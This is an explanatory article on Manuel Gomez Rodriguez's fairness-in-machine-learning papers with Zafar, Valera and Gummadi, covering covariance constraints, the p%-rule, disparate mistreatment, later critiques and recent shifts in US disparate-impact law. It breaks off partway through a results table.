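# Manuel Gomez Rodriguez's work on algorithmic fairness with Zafar, Valera and Gummadi

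## The three papers and the legal ideas they start from

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of computer science that studies whether automated decisions treat social groups fairly and how to build systems that do. Banks, employers and courts use automated systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Most of these systems learn from records of past decisions, so they can reproduce any prejudice in those records. Between 2015 and 2020, the computer scientist Manuel Gomez Rodriguez co-wrote three papers on the problem. The papers use the same mathematical terms and largely the same legal terms, which come from United States employment law.

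Gomez Rodriguez received a doctorate in electrical engineering from Stanford University in 2013 and has been on the faculty of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany since November 2014. His later research is on machine learning that supports human decision makers instead of replacing them, which the European Commission's CORDIS website covers in a page on his work, *AI just needs a little of that human touch*.

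Muhammad Bilal Zafar, Isabel Valera, Gomez Rodriguez and Krishna Gummadi, all then at the same institute, wrote two of the papers together. In *Fairness Constraints*, they trained classifiers to give favourable decisions to different groups at similar rates. They posted the paper in July 2015 and published it in 2017 at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, presented at the World Wide Web Conference in April 2017, they used the term "disparate mistreatment" for error rates that differ between groups.

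Niki Kilbertus, Gomez Rodriguez, Bernhard Schölkopf, Krikamol Muandet and Valera wrote the remaining paper, *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019), which appeared at AISTATS in 2020. They studied how to learn fair decisions when a refused applicant leaves no outcome to learn from. Zafar and Gummadi did not co-write this paper, so only Gomez Rodriguez and Valera co-wrote all three.

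### How a classifier learns from past decisions

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as "hire" and "do not hire". Its input is a list of facts about each person, called features, which the papers write as x. The training data pair each x with a label y, which is 1 for the favourable class and −1 for the other. A training procedure uses these pairs to derive a rule that predicts a label ŷ for people whose label nobody knows yet.

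Suppose an employer records two features, years of experience and a test mark out of ten, and that training has produced this score:

2 × experience + test mark − 10

The classifier accepts an applicant with three years of experience and a mark of 6, who scores +2, and refuses one with two years and a mark of 4, who scores −2. On a chart with experience on one axis and test marks on the other, the combinations that score exactly zero form a straight line called the decision boundary. With three features the boundary would be a plane, and with more, the equivalent surface in a higher dimension.

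The score also shows how far a case lies from the boundary and on which side, which is why the papers call it the signed distance. (The distance a ruler would measure is the score divided by a constant, √5 in this example, so that +2 becomes about 0.89. For linear classifiers Zafar and colleagues use the undivided score, which always has the same sign.)

Training chooses the numbers in the rule, here 2, 1 and −10, which the papers together call θ. Logistic regression, one of the two kinds of classifier in *Fairness Constraints*, turns a signed distance d into a probability of the favourable label, 1/(1 + e^−d). A distance of +2 becomes 0.88 and a distance of −2 becomes 0.12. The penalty for each past case, called the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the rule gave to the recorded label. If the employer hired the applicant at +2, the loss is 0.13; if not, it is 2.13. Training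 searches for the θ with the smallest total loss over all past cases.

This procedure does not distinguish good past decisions from bad ones. Sometimes the label is a ground truth, a real outcome such as whether a borrower repaid. In hiring, it is often only a manager's decision, and the classifier's loss increases when it disagrees with that decision, even if the manager was prejudiced. Zafar and colleagues assume that biased labels still carry some information about the correct ones, and note that learning from them would otherwise be pointless.

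Deleting the sensitive attribute, the trait used to compare groups, such as race or gender, is an obvious remedy that often fails. In an invented example that shows why, an employer has records on 100 men and 100 women. Past managers considered only gender, and hired 70 of the men and 30 of the women. The training data omit gender and keep one other feature, whether the applicant ever took a career break. Sixty of the women and 20 of the men had taken one.

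Among the 80 people with a career break, the managers had hired 30% of the women and 70% of the men, or 18 + 14 = 32 people (40%). Among the 120 without a break, they had hired 12 + 56 = 68 (57%). The rule that matches their decisions most often is therefore to accept everyone without a break and reject everyone with one. It accepts 80% of the men and 40% of the women. Career breaks had not affected the managers' choices, and the classifier did not use gender, yet the gap between men and women is still 40 percentage points. The break served as a stand-in for gender because the two are correlated. Real data sets have dozens of such features, and removing every one that correlates with race or gender could leave little to predict with.

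### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American discrimination law has separate names for the two things that come apart in this example. Disparate treatment is a decision that changes when only the person's sensitive attribute changes. With the sensitive attribute written as z and coded 0 or 1, Zafar and colleagues express its absence as

P(ŷ | x, z) = P(ŷ | x)

Once a person's other features x are known, learning z does not change the probability of each decision. The career-break rule meets this condition, since a man and a woman with the same history get the same decision.

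Disparate impact means that favourable decisions go to groups at different rates. Its absence, also called demographic parity, is the condition

P(ŷ = 1 | z = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = 1)

This condition does not include x. It compares whole groups, regardless of how their members differ in experience or test marks, and does not depend on whether any decision was correct. The career-break rule badly violates this condition.

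A rule can also involve disparate treatment without disparate impact. Zafar and colleagues made up an example with six pedestrians, three men and three women, whom police may stop on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon. The two signs are a suspicious bulge in the clothing and closeness to a crime scene. One classifier stops a man who has both signs but not a woman who has both, which is disparate treatment. It stops two of the three men and two of the three women, so there is no disparate impact. Another classifier ignores gender and stops anyone with either sign, but it has a disparate impact because it stops all three men and only two of the women.

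Exact equality of rates is a strict standard, and for practical purposes *Fairness Constraints* adopts a looser one, the p%-rule, which requires the lower group's rate of favourable decisions to be at least p% of the higher group's. The usual American benchmark is p = 80. If an employer hires 30% of the women who apply and 50% of the men, the ratio is 60%, and the employer fails. The employer could pass by hiring more women, raising their rate to 40%, or by hiring fewer men, lowering theirs to 37.5%, and either change satisfies the rule equally well. Because the rule compares ratios, whether a given gap passes depends on how high the rates are. Rates of 80% and 95% pass despite a gap of 15 points, while rates of 1% and 2% fail with a gap of one point.

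The 80% figure comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Enforcement agencies have treated a ratio below 80% as evidence of disparate impact, but that evidence does not prove that an employer broke the law. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that anti-discrimination law contains no numerical formula, and they treat the rule as one workable way to quantify disparate impact.

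*Fairness Constraints* tries to avoid both kinds of unfairness at once. A classifier that doesn't use z avoids disparate treatment but may still produce disparate impact. Using z to set different thresholds for men and women can even out the rates, but that is disparate treatment. The paper therefore uses z only during training, in a constraint that limits how strongly z covaries with the signed distance, and keeps it out of the final decision rule. Kilbertus and colleagues allow their decision rules to take the sensitive attribute as an input, so a rule that satisfies demographic parity, their main fairness criterion, can still involve disparate treatment.

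### Business necessity and *Ricci v. DeStefano*

Disparate impact entered American law in 1971 with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The case's history appears in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that opposes the doctrine as agencies have applied it. Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately shut out Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still held the requirements unlawful under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. Disparate-impact liability also exists in housing and credit law, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding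 Disparate-Impact Liability*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

The *Griggs* decision allowed employers a defence of business necessity, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then argue that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact. A fire service that requires applicants to carry a heavy load up a ladder will probably reject more women than men, but it can probably defend the test.

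Zafar and colleagues treat the defence as an optimisation problem, in which an employer may cause some disparate impact to meet a performance goal, provided that the impact is the least possible under that goal. A second version of their method does this by minimising the disparity while keeping accuracy above a floor. They knew of no earlier work on fair classifiers that had dealt with the defence. Their reading is somewhat stricter than the statute, because Title VII does not make the employer search for the least harmful option but leaves the challenger to find a less harmful one.

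Both 2017 papers also cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court decision. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave an exam to decide whom to promote, and white firefighters did better than the others. Fearing a disparate-impact suit, the city threw out the results. The Court ruled that using race in this way to correct an unequal outcome was itself unlawful disparate treatment. An employer may do so only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and New Haven had none.

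*Fairness Constraints* cites the case as a warning against consulting the sensitive attribute when making a decision. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* uses it to support the broader argument that, where the ground truth is known, forcing equal rates risks "reverse-discrimination against qualified candidates". The narrower use fits the case better. New Haven discarded the results after it had seen who passed, and the majority said an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. The Court had no occasion to consider whether training a classifier under a fairness constraint counts as that kind of advance design.

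### US law since the papers appeared

The legal framing of these papers dates from 2017. The statute has not changed since, but the federal government now opposes disparate-impact liability. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (Federal Register, 2025). He told every agency to give low priority to enforcing it, and told the Attorney General to start repealing the disparate-impact rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which governs programmes that receive federal money.

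The Justice Department rescinded its Title VI provisions in December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, also renounced disparate-impact cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

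The main event for employment came on 9 June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued an opinion telling the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that its guidelines, including those of 1978, are unconstitutional. In the Office's view, they allow liability for unequal effects alone, regardless of the employer's likely intent, and so push employers to decide by race. The Office also narrowed the obligations that *Fairness Constraints* took as its model. To prove business necessity, an employer would need only to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The Justice Department listed aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and SAT scores among the practices that employers could use without fear of liability merely because groups fare differently. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal,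 for review, to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Title VII remains in force. The opinion does not block private suits or state-law claims, as lawyers noted in the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), and it binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. An employer whose hiring software rejects one group far more often than another can still lose in court, though a federal agency is now unlikely to bring the case.

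The courts may go further. In *Ricci* the justices did not decide whether avoiding disparate-impact liability by such means violates the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the "war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, returned to that passage on the day of the June opinion. On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. Parents allege that the district designed a race-neutral admissions policy to admit more Black and Latino children at the expense of Asian Americans. The first court to hear the suit dismissed it because Asian Americans were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*,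 reported that the justices will consider whether a group that is not underrepresented must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. The ruling could also affect employment law, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

For a classifier of the kind Zafar and colleagues built, the question of intent may matter more than whether the 80% rule survives. They test for disparate treatment only in the trained classifier, which passes if the sensitive attribute z is not an input. The Office of Legal Counsel holds that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Adding a training constraint to bring two racial groups' acceptance rates closer together has such a purpose on its face. If the courts adopted the Office's view, a classifier could satisfy P(ŷ | x, z) = P(ŷ | x) exactly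 and still expose its owner to a claim of disparate treatment.

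## Equal rates of favourable decisions and the covariance constraint

In practice, it is very hard to get a classifier that passes the p%-rule by the obvious method of adding the rule to training as a condition. The training procedure would have to find the θ with the smallest loss among those that satisfy the rule.

Training usually improves θ in small steps, following the slope of the function at each step. Acceptance rates have no useful slope. In the employer's rule from the previous section, 2 × experience + test mark − 10, changing the −10 to −10.1 affects nobody unless an applicant had scored between 0 and 0.1. Otherwise both groups' rates stay the same, which gives no information about which change would narrow the gap. When an applicant does cross the decision boundary, their group's rate jumps.

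The gap between the groups' rates is also not convex. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so a procedure that keeps going downhill must end at the lowest point. The gap is zero if an employer accepts everyone or no one, but it may be large for the rules in between. Its shape is therefore a hill with a low point on either side, and a downhill search can easily end at a poor solution.

### Covariance as a stand-in for the p%-rule

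Zafar and colleagues replaced the rule with a surrogate, a quantity that is easy to optimise and takes the place of the one they really wanted. They called it the decision boundary covariance:

(1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄) d_θ(x_i)

Here N is the number of people in the training data, z_i is person i's sensitive attribute, z̄ is the average of z, and d_θ(x_i) is the person's signed distance from the boundary. If z is 0 or 1, then z̄ is the share of people with z = 1. Each of them adds (1 − z̄) times their distance to the sum, and everyone else adds −z̄ times theirs. With μ₁ and μ₀ for the two groups' mean distances, the expression simplifies to

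z̄(1 − z̄)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The covariance is therefore the difference between the groups' average scores, multiplied by a constant that depends on the sizes of the groups. The constant is 0.25 when the groups are equally large, but only 0.046 in one of the paper's data sets, where the smaller group makes up 5% of the people. A covariance of 0.1 corresponds to a difference in average scores of 0.4 in the first case and 2.2 in the second, so the same limit can be strict on one data set and lax on another.

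For a linear classifier the distance is a weighted sum of the features, which makes the covariance linear in θ. It has a slope everywhere, and limiting its size keeps the training problem convex. (The paper derives this from the convexity of d_θ, which would not be enough by itself, because z_i − z̄ is negative for some people. The argument works because d_θ is linear.)

### The two training problems

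In the main version of the method, the user picks a limit c and solves

minimise L(θ) subject to −c ≤ (1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄) d_θ(x_i) ≤ c

where L(θ) is the ordinary training loss. A large c changes nothing, and c = 0 forces the groups' average scores to be equal. For an attribute with several values, such as race, or for several attributes at once, the user adds a pair of limits for each.

The other version, which the authors wrote with the business necessity defence in mind, swaps the goal and the condition:

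minimise |(1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄) d_θ(x_i)| subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) L(θ*)

Here θ* is the result of ordinary training, and γ is the fractional increase in loss that the employer will tolerate, so γ = 0.1 allows the loss to rise by 10%. The paper describes γ = 0 as giving the greatest fairness available without reducing accuracy. But usually only one θ has the smallest loss, and then γ = 0 gives back the original classifier.

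The second problem also has a per-person form, which limits each individual's loss L_i(θ) to (1 + γ_i) L_i(θ*). An applicant whom the employer hired in the past might score +2 under ordinary training, for a loss of 0.13. Her new score cannot fall below +2 if γ_i = 0, or below zero if γ_i is about 4.5, so the new classifier still accepts her in both cases. An employer can use this form to guarantee that nobody in a chosen set of people loses a favourable decision.

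Because both problems are convex, no other θ lowers either the loss or the covariance without raising the other. This guarantee does not extend to accuracy and the p%-rule, which an employer or a court would care about. Those depend only on the decisions, and moving an applicant from +2 to +1 changes the loss and the covariance without changing the decision.

### The experiments

Zafar and colleagues first tested the constraint on artificial data, in which they could set how strongly the sensitive attribute correlated with the label. The figures come from a longer version of the paper, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2019, which also covers their work on error rates. With a moderate correlation, ordinary logistic regression was 87% accurate and accepted 33% of one group and 74% of the other. A covariance limit brought the rates to 44% and 62%, at 82% accuracy, and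 a tighter limit brought them to 50% and 51%, at 74% accuracy. With a stronger correlation, making the rates nearly equal lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points. These large losses follow from the design of the data, because a classifier cannot match labels that are closely linked to the attribute and also accept both groups at equal rates.

The two real data sets, Adult and Bank, were less extreme. Adult covers 45,222 people, labelled by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Bank covers 41,188 bank clients, labelled by whether they signed up for a term deposit. The sensitive attributes were gender and race in Adult and being between 25 and 60 years old in Bank. Gomez Rodriguez and his colleagues split each data set at random five times, each time training on 70% of the people and testing on the other 30%, and averaged the results.

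Without a constraint, logistic regression was 84.6% accurate on Adult and gave the favourable label to 8% of women and 26% of men. On Bank it was 91.1% accurate, with rates of 6% for clients aged 25 to 60 and 25% for the rest. On both data sets, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher falls far short of the 80% benchmark. Tightening the covariance limit brought the rates closer together, and at zero covariance they were roughly equal. Accuracy, reported mostly as curves, declined modestly under the constraint.

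They compared their method with two earlier ones. Kamishima and colleagues' regularised logistic regression, which adds a penalty for unfairness to the loss, did slightly worse on Adult and slightly better on Bank, but it needs to know each person's sensitive attribute when it makes a decision. Kamiran and Calders' preferential sampling, which alters the training data, does not need it at that point, but it never reached the 80% mark. Adult has five categories for race, and the constraint brought their rates close together except for "Other", which had only 353 people.

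The constrained classifiers reached equal rates in different ways on the two data sets. On Adult, they moved some men to the unfavourable class and some women to the favourable one. On Bank, they only took favourable decisions away from the younger and older clients, because this reduced accuracy less, but a bank looking for customers would be unlikely to want that. When the per-person constraint was used to protect everyone in the better-off group whom the original classifier had accepted, the new classifier accepted more people from both groups but was less accurate at the same level of fairness.

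Accuracy is a weak measure on these data. Only 11% of the Bank clients took the deposit, so a rule that rejects everyone is 88.7% accurate and treats the age groups identically. Unconstrained training beats that rule by 2.4 points, so no sensible constraint could have lowered accuracy much. On Adult, the same rule is 75.2% accurate.

Neither data set fits the method's purpose very well, either. Gomez Rodriguez and his co-authors recommend equal rates for settings in which the labels are past decisions that may have been prejudiced. The labels in Adult record what people earned, and those in Bank record what clients did. Unequal pay may well reflect discrimination, but a correct guess about someone's income is not a biased decision, and the researchers acknowledge that equal rates can mislead where the ground truth is known. The experiments show that the constraint narrows gaps between groups,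 but they give little evidence about whether it repairs prejudiced decisions.

### When covariance and acceptance rates disagree

Equal average distances do not imply equal acceptance rates. Suppose four people in one group have distances 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four in another have −1, −1, −1 and 3. In each group the extreme value cancels the other three, so both averages are zero. The covariance is therefore zero, and the classifier satisfies the strictest possible limit. Yet it accepts 75% of the first group and 25% of the second, a ratio of 33%.

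The covariance can also be nonzero when both groups have the same acceptance rate. Suppose one group has two people, at distances 1 and −1, and the other has two, at 5 and −1. The classifier accepts half of each group, but the average distances are 0 and 2 and the covariance is 0.5. This contradicts a remark in both versions of the paper that equal acceptance rates make the covariance approximately zero in a large enough sample. Copying these four people a million times would leave the covariance at 0.5. The remark would be true if the groups had the same distribution of distances, but equal rates only require the same share of people above zero.

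Zhang, Wu and Wu (2018), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, published two counterexamples. In one, a linear surrogate is zero although the acceptance rates differ by 25 points. In the other, the surrogate is 0.5 although the rates are equal. Their method limits the gap from above with one curve and from below with another, using formulas that convert limits on the curves into limits on the true gap. On the Adult data set and a Dutch data set, they achieved smaller gaps than the covariance method. They published a later version as *On Convexity and Bounds of Fairness-aware Classification* (2019).

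Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, criticised both approaches. They pointed out that the covariance does not depend on the intercept, the constant term in the score (the −10 in the employer's rule). In the first example above, adding 2 to all eight distances changes the acceptance rates from 75% and 25% to 75% and 100%, and subtracting 2 changes them to 0% and 25%. Both averages shift equally in each case, so the covariance stays at zero and all three rules count as equally fair under the constraint.

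They also found that the constraint has little effect on flexible classifiers. In a test with 1,000 training cases from Adult, tightening the fairness limit made no difference to the gap in acceptance rates unless they also forced the classifier to be simple. A flexible classifier can satisfy the constraint by pushing a few people's scores far up or down, which shifts the average but changes almost no decisions. With the bounds by Wu and colleagues, the training problem on one small data set had no solution unless the user permitted a gap of more than 1.13 in both directions, even though a gap between two rates can never exceed 1.

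Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, attributed much of the problem to people far from the decision boundary. They counted 7.6% of cases in the Adult data set as unusually distant, and nearly all such cases in their data sets were on the accepting side. A few such people can dominate an average, which makes the surrogate inaccurate and unstable. They cite Friedler and colleagues (2019) for the finding that the covariance method's results are unstable.

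Their replacement passes each distance through a bounded curve before averaging:

G(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−wd))

All values lie between 0 and 1, so no single person can count for much more than one decision. In the example with rates of 75% and 25%, where the covariance is zero, the averages of G differ by 0.12 when w = 1 and by 0.49 when w = 5, close to the true gap of 0.50. In their experiments on Adult, Bank and a set of criminal records, the bounded curve gave fairer results than the unbounded surrogates at similar accuracy. However, the problem is no longer convex, and a large w brings back the flat regions that made the p%-rule hard to optimise.

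Zafar and colleagues had conceded part of this from the start. In 2017 they wrote that the relation between covariance and the p%-rule was "only empirically observed", and that an exact formula would be hard to derive because it depends on the classifier and the data. In a footnote to the 2019 version, they added that they call covariance a proxy because zero covariance does not imply equal rates. In one experiment in that version, a classifier with a curved boundary and a covariance limit of zero accepted 45% of one group and 37% of the other.

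For a simple classifier, this weakness is manageable. Users can easily detect a failure of the surrogate by measuring the acceptance rates after training, and can then change the covariance limit c or move the intercept. However, the method does not guarantee that some value of c will produce the desired rates.

### The hair-length objection

Zafar and colleagues claimed that their method complies with the legal ban on disparate treatment because it uses the sensitive attribute only in training. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argued that such methods satisfy the letter of the ban but defeat its purpose.

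They argue that if the other features completely reveal a person's gender, a classifier can infer it and apply any rule that uses it, including different standards for men and women. In practice the features reveal gender only partly, and the classifier then favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it.

Lipton and colleagues illustrated this with 2,000 invented job applicants. Past managers had considered only work experience, and people with more than about ten years were likely to be hired. The men averaged 11 years and the women 5. The data also included hair length, which had played no part in hiring but was greater among women. Lipton and colleagues ran Zafar and colleagues' code on these data. The unconstrained classifier was 96% accurate, and its hiring rate for women was 26% of its rate for men. The constrained classifier raised that ratio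 to 105% by favouring long hair, but its accuracy fell to 74%. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the managers would have hired, and it accepted some long-haired men with too little experience.

A test on about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme gave a similar result. The researchers simulated past prejudice by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections, and trained classifiers with and without the constraint. Five of the 43 test applicants who lost their place because of the constraint were women, and all five had features more typical of male applicants.

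Lipton and colleagues prefer to use the attribute openly, with a separate threshold for each group. They proved that, for any given pair of acceptance rates, the most accurate rule accepts the people in each group with the highest probability of a favourable label. A rule that does not use the attribute can at best match its accuracy. On the admissions data, the covariance method could not raise the ratio of women's to men's admission rates above 77.6%, while separate thresholds raised it to about 100% and lowered accuracy by less than one additional percentage point. Zafar and colleagues also found, in their 2019 experiments, that separate thresholds gave the best results of all the methods they compared.

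Lipton and colleagues tested the constraint on 32,561 people from Adult and found that it barely changed the ratio of women's to men's rates, which was 29% with the constraint and 31% without it. This result is harder to reconcile with the original paper, in which Zafar and colleagues reached nearly equal rates on Adult. Lipton and colleagues attributed such failures to the approximate optimisation and did not base their argument on them.

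Dropping hair length from the data would not solve the problem, because experience would then be the only feature. The difference in average scores would be the weight on experience times six years. Requiring zero covariance would force that weight to zero, so the classifier would give every applicant the same decision. The method can equalise rates only by giving weight to features that correlate with gender.

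Still, an employer cannot always use separate thresholds, because applying them requires knowing each applicant's gender and is explicit disparate treatment. Zafar and colleagues offer a method for cases where the law forbids this. In the 2019 version, they claim only to avoid explicit disparate treatment, and note that deliberate discrimination through a correlated feature such as location is also unlawful. Lipton and colleagues accept that training of this kind is "well aligned" with *Ricci*, because it resembles designing a fair test in advance. The per-person constraint also partly addresses the problem of the short-haired women. An employer can require that every woman whom the original classifier accepted stays accepted, although this protects only the women in the training data and loses some accuracy.

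This is a defence of the method as a way to comply with a ban on using the attribute, but it does not make the method fair to individuals. The experienced woman who loses a job because of her hair has a legitimate complaint under any theory of fairness based on more than group totals.

### Later use

The covariance constraint spread because it is simple. A programmer can add it to an existing training problem as one linear condition. Yao and colleagues list later work that applied it to differential privacy (adding noise to protect personal data), meta-learning (learning from many related tasks) and training with partly unlabelled data. The Python library scikit-lego and the R package fairml also include the constraint.

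Research on fairness without the attribute at decision time continues. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) treats the "aware" setting, in which the predictor may use the attribute, and the "unaware" one together, for systems that predict a number instead of a class. As in the covariance method, the user can choose partial fairness, here by setting the strength λ of a penalty. The method matches inputs in pairs. If the predictions for a pair would be h₁ and h₂ without the penalty, the difference that remains is

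(h₁ − h₂)/(1 + λ(a₁ + a₂))

where a₁ and a₂ are positive weights. With both weights equal to 1, predictions of 10 and 4 end up 2 apart when λ = 1 and 0.3 apart when λ = 10. As λ grows, the groups' entire distributions of predictions become the same. Tightening the covariance limit to zero equalises only their averages.

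## Equal error rates: disparate mistreatment

Equal rates of favourable decisions make most sense when nobody can tell which past decisions were right. But once its loans have ended, a bank knows which borrowers repaid. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar and colleagues proposed another standard for such cases.

Zafar and colleagues argue that ground truth, where the decision maker knows it, can justify different acceptance rates between groups. Suppose that 80% of one group's applicants would repay a loan and 60% of another's. A bank that lent to exactly those people would make no mistakes but would still cause a disparate impact. It could equalise its lending rates only by refusing people who would repay or lending to people who would not. They conclude that fairness should concern mistakes, and that error rates should be equal across groups. They call a difference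 in error rates disparate mistreatment.

The last step needs more support than they give it. Ground truth makes it possible to count mistakes, and a perfect classifier makes none in any group, but it doesn't follow that an imperfect classifier must have equal error rates across groups to be fair. Much of the later criticism concerns this step.

### Five ways to count mistakes

Suppose 100 people apply for loans, of whom 60 would repay and 40 would not. The bank lends to 45 of the 60 and 5 of the 40. It makes 20 mistakes: 15 false negatives (good borrowers refused) and 5 false positives (bad borrowers accepted). Zafar and colleagues list five rates that describe such mistakes.

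| Measure | Mistakes as a share of | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall misclassification rate | all decisions | 20/100 = 20% |
| False positive rate | people who would not repay | 5/40 = 12.5% |
| False negative rate | people who would repay | 15/60 = 25% |
| False discovery rate | people accepted | 5/50 = 10% |
| False omission rate | people refused | 15/50 = 30% |

Each measure gives its own version of disparate mistreatment. For false positives, its absence is the condition

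P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 0, y = −1) = P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 1, y = −1)

The right error rate to equalize depends on which mistake does more harm. Zafar and colleagues suggest equal false positive rates for decisions about jailing defendants before trial, since it may be worse to jail an innocent person than to release a guilty one. For loans, they suggest equal false negative rates, which protect people who deserve credit.

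Zafar and colleagues' training method covers only the overall error, false positive and false negative rates. The denominators of the other two, the false discovery and false omission rates, depend on whom the classifier accepts, and the team left these rates to future work as computationally too difficult.

### Six pedestrians and three classifiers

The invented example of six pedestrians, whom police may stop on suspicion of carrying a weapon, also illustrates disparate mistreatment. The table follows Zafar and colleagues' 2019 version and adds whether each pedestrian really has a weapon.

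| Pedestrian | Bulge in clothing | Near crime scene | Has weapon | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | stop | stop |
| Man 2 | yes | no | yes | stop | stop | – |
| Man 3 | no | yes | no | stop | – | stop |
| Woman 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | – | stop |
| Woman 2 | yes | no | no | stop | stop | stop |
| Woman 3 | no | no | yes | – | stop | – |

C1 misses none of the armed men but one of the two armed women, so its false negative rates are 0% for men and 50% for women. C2 makes no mistakes about men, but it misses one of the two armed women and stops the only unarmed one. Both classifiers therefore involve disparate mistreatment. C3 misses half of the armed people of each gender and stops every unarmed person, so its error rates are the same for men and women.

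Yet C3 is the worst of the three at finding weapons, misjudging four of the six people while C1 misjudges three and C2 two. Reversing all of C3's decisions would leave the error rates equal and halve the number of mistakes. Equal error rates can therefore still be high, and a classifier can meet the standard by treating one group worse without treating the other better.

### Training with a limit on errors

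Error rates are as hard to optimise directly as acceptance rates, so Zafar and colleagues again used a covariance as a surrogate. This time they replaced the signed distance d with

g_θ(y, x) = min(0, y · d_θ(x))

When a decision is correct, y and d have the same sign and g is zero. When it is wrong, g is minus the distance from the boundary. A borrower who defaulted (y = −1) after scoring +2 has g = −2, while one who defaulted after scoring −2 has g = 0. Training then solves

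minimise L(θ) subject to −c ≤ (1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄) g_θ(y_i, x_i) ≤ c

Setting g to zero for everyone with y = 1 targets false positives, and setting it to zero for everyone with y = −1 targets false negatives. A user who wants to equalise both rates adds both constraints.

This problem is no longer convex. For a linear boundary, g is concave, so its graph is shaped like an upside-down bowl. Zafar and colleagues call it convex, but the slip is harmless because the constraint adds one group's g and subtracts the other's, which gives a difference between two convex functions either way. Solvers for such convex-concave programs typically replace the part that curves the wrong way with a straight-line approximation at the current θ, solve the resulting convex problem and repeat. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the best solution.

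Like the earlier covariance, the surrogate has the weakness that one mistake at a distance of 4 counts as much as four mistakes at a distance of 1. The 2017 version had a further flaw when base rates, the shares of people with y = 1, differed between groups. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 80 people in one and 40 in the other have a negative true label. If the classifier makes eight false positives in each group, all at the same distance, the 2017 covariance is zero, but the false positive rates are 10% and 20%. Zafar and colleagues corrected this in 2019 by calculating the covariance only over people with a negative true label.

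### Equalized odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) developed the same idea at the same time in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Their fairness criterion, "equalized odds", requires a classifier to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in every group. A weaker version, "equal opportunity", requires only that people who deserve the favourable decision have the same chance of getting it, whichever group they belong to.

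They also use incentives to argue for equal error rates. A bank with poor information about one group will make more mistakes about that group. Under equalized odds, the bank can't leave those applicants with the extra mistakes, because it must lower its performance on every group to a level it can reach for all of them. This gives the bank a motive to collect better data.

Hardt and colleagues adjust the classifier after training. Their post-processing method sets a separate threshold for each group and, where thresholds alone cannot equalise both rates, makes some decisions at random. It needs only the classifier's scores, the outcomes and the sensitive attribute. But because it uses separate thresholds, it involves disparate treatment, which the covariance method can avoid.

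"Equalized odds" became the usual name for the criterion. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives disparate mistreatment as an alternative name, while *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) uses equalized odds for the criterion and disparate mistreatment for the size of the violation. The older term now appears mainly alongside two related legal terms, disparate treatment and disparate impact, as in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which sorts fairness definitions into these three categories.

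### Results on artificial data

Zafar and colleagues tested their method on three artificial data sets. In one, only the false positive rates differed between the groups, and the constraint reduced the gap from 0.19 to 0.02 and accuracy from 0.85 to 0.80. In another, one group had more false positives and the other more false negatives, so moving the boundary to fix one gap also fixed the other.

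The hardest case was a data set in which one group had higher rates of both false positives and false negatives. Each gap is that group's error rate minus the other group's.

| Constraint | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
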